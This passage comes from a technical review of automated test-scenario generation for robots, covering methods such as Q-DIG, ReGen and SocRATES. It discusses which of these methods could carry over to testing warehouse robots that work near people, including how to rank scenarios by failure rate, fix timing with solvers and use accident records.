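In these systems, code checks format, geometry and physics, while people judge meaning. Either can assess whether a scenario is solvable. Q-DIG uses the robot's own successes to measure this, while RedVLA and ReGen leave it largely to people. Robot arms are also easier to score than robots that move among people, because a program can often check an object's final position. VISOR uses video judges for cases where that check isn't enough.

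### What carries over to a warehouse?

Q-DIG's use of occasional success would suit RVSG if the ranking were changed. A scenario in which the robot hits the packer nine times out of ten is more serious than one in which it does so half the time, but $p(1-p)$ ranks it lower. A tester could instead accept any scenario that the robot passes at least once and rank the accepted ones by failure rate. If the robot never passes, a route search can still show whether the scenario is solvable.

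ReGen's solver addresses RVSG's timing problem. In the worked example, the model had to give the packer a longer errand, but a solver could directly choose a suitable starting point or walking speed. The solver would still need an estimate of the robot's speed, so a trigger based on the robot's position, as in SocRATES, would have to correct any resulting timing error during the run.

Working backwards from a robot's behaviour to its possible causes should carry over too. A tester could ask why a robot might stop abruptly in an aisle and get answers such as a worker stepping out, a pallet jack blocking the route or a fallen box. Each of these changes what the robot has to do. A prompt that asks why the worker is in the aisle may change only the backstory.

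Searching for difficult instructions is useful only for robots that take instructions in words. PAL's tests give the robot a route, so there is no wording to vary. Karnik and colleagues suggest extending their method to navigation robots that follow spoken or written directions, but they tested it only on arms.

The driving methods also depend on road maps and traffic rules, which a warehouse may not have. The program uses the map to work out what "in the next lane" means and which way traffic should move. Rules about who has to give way help decide whether the car under test caused a collision. An open warehouse floor has no lanes, and two people may reasonably pass each other on either side. But some sites have one-way aisles or require vehicles to yield to people on foot, and a tester could add those rules to the map and the requirement.

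Records of past accidents are harder to replace. The standard driving scenarios in ReGen's comparison follow a crash classification from the US road safety agency, and AutoSimTest uses records of drone incidents. RVSG and SocRATES have no such records. ASIMOV uses hospital injury reports for some of its text questions, but a report of someone falling off a chair is little help in understanding how people and delivery robots collide. A manufacturer's own records of emergency stops, customer complaints and failed field tests would be more relevant.
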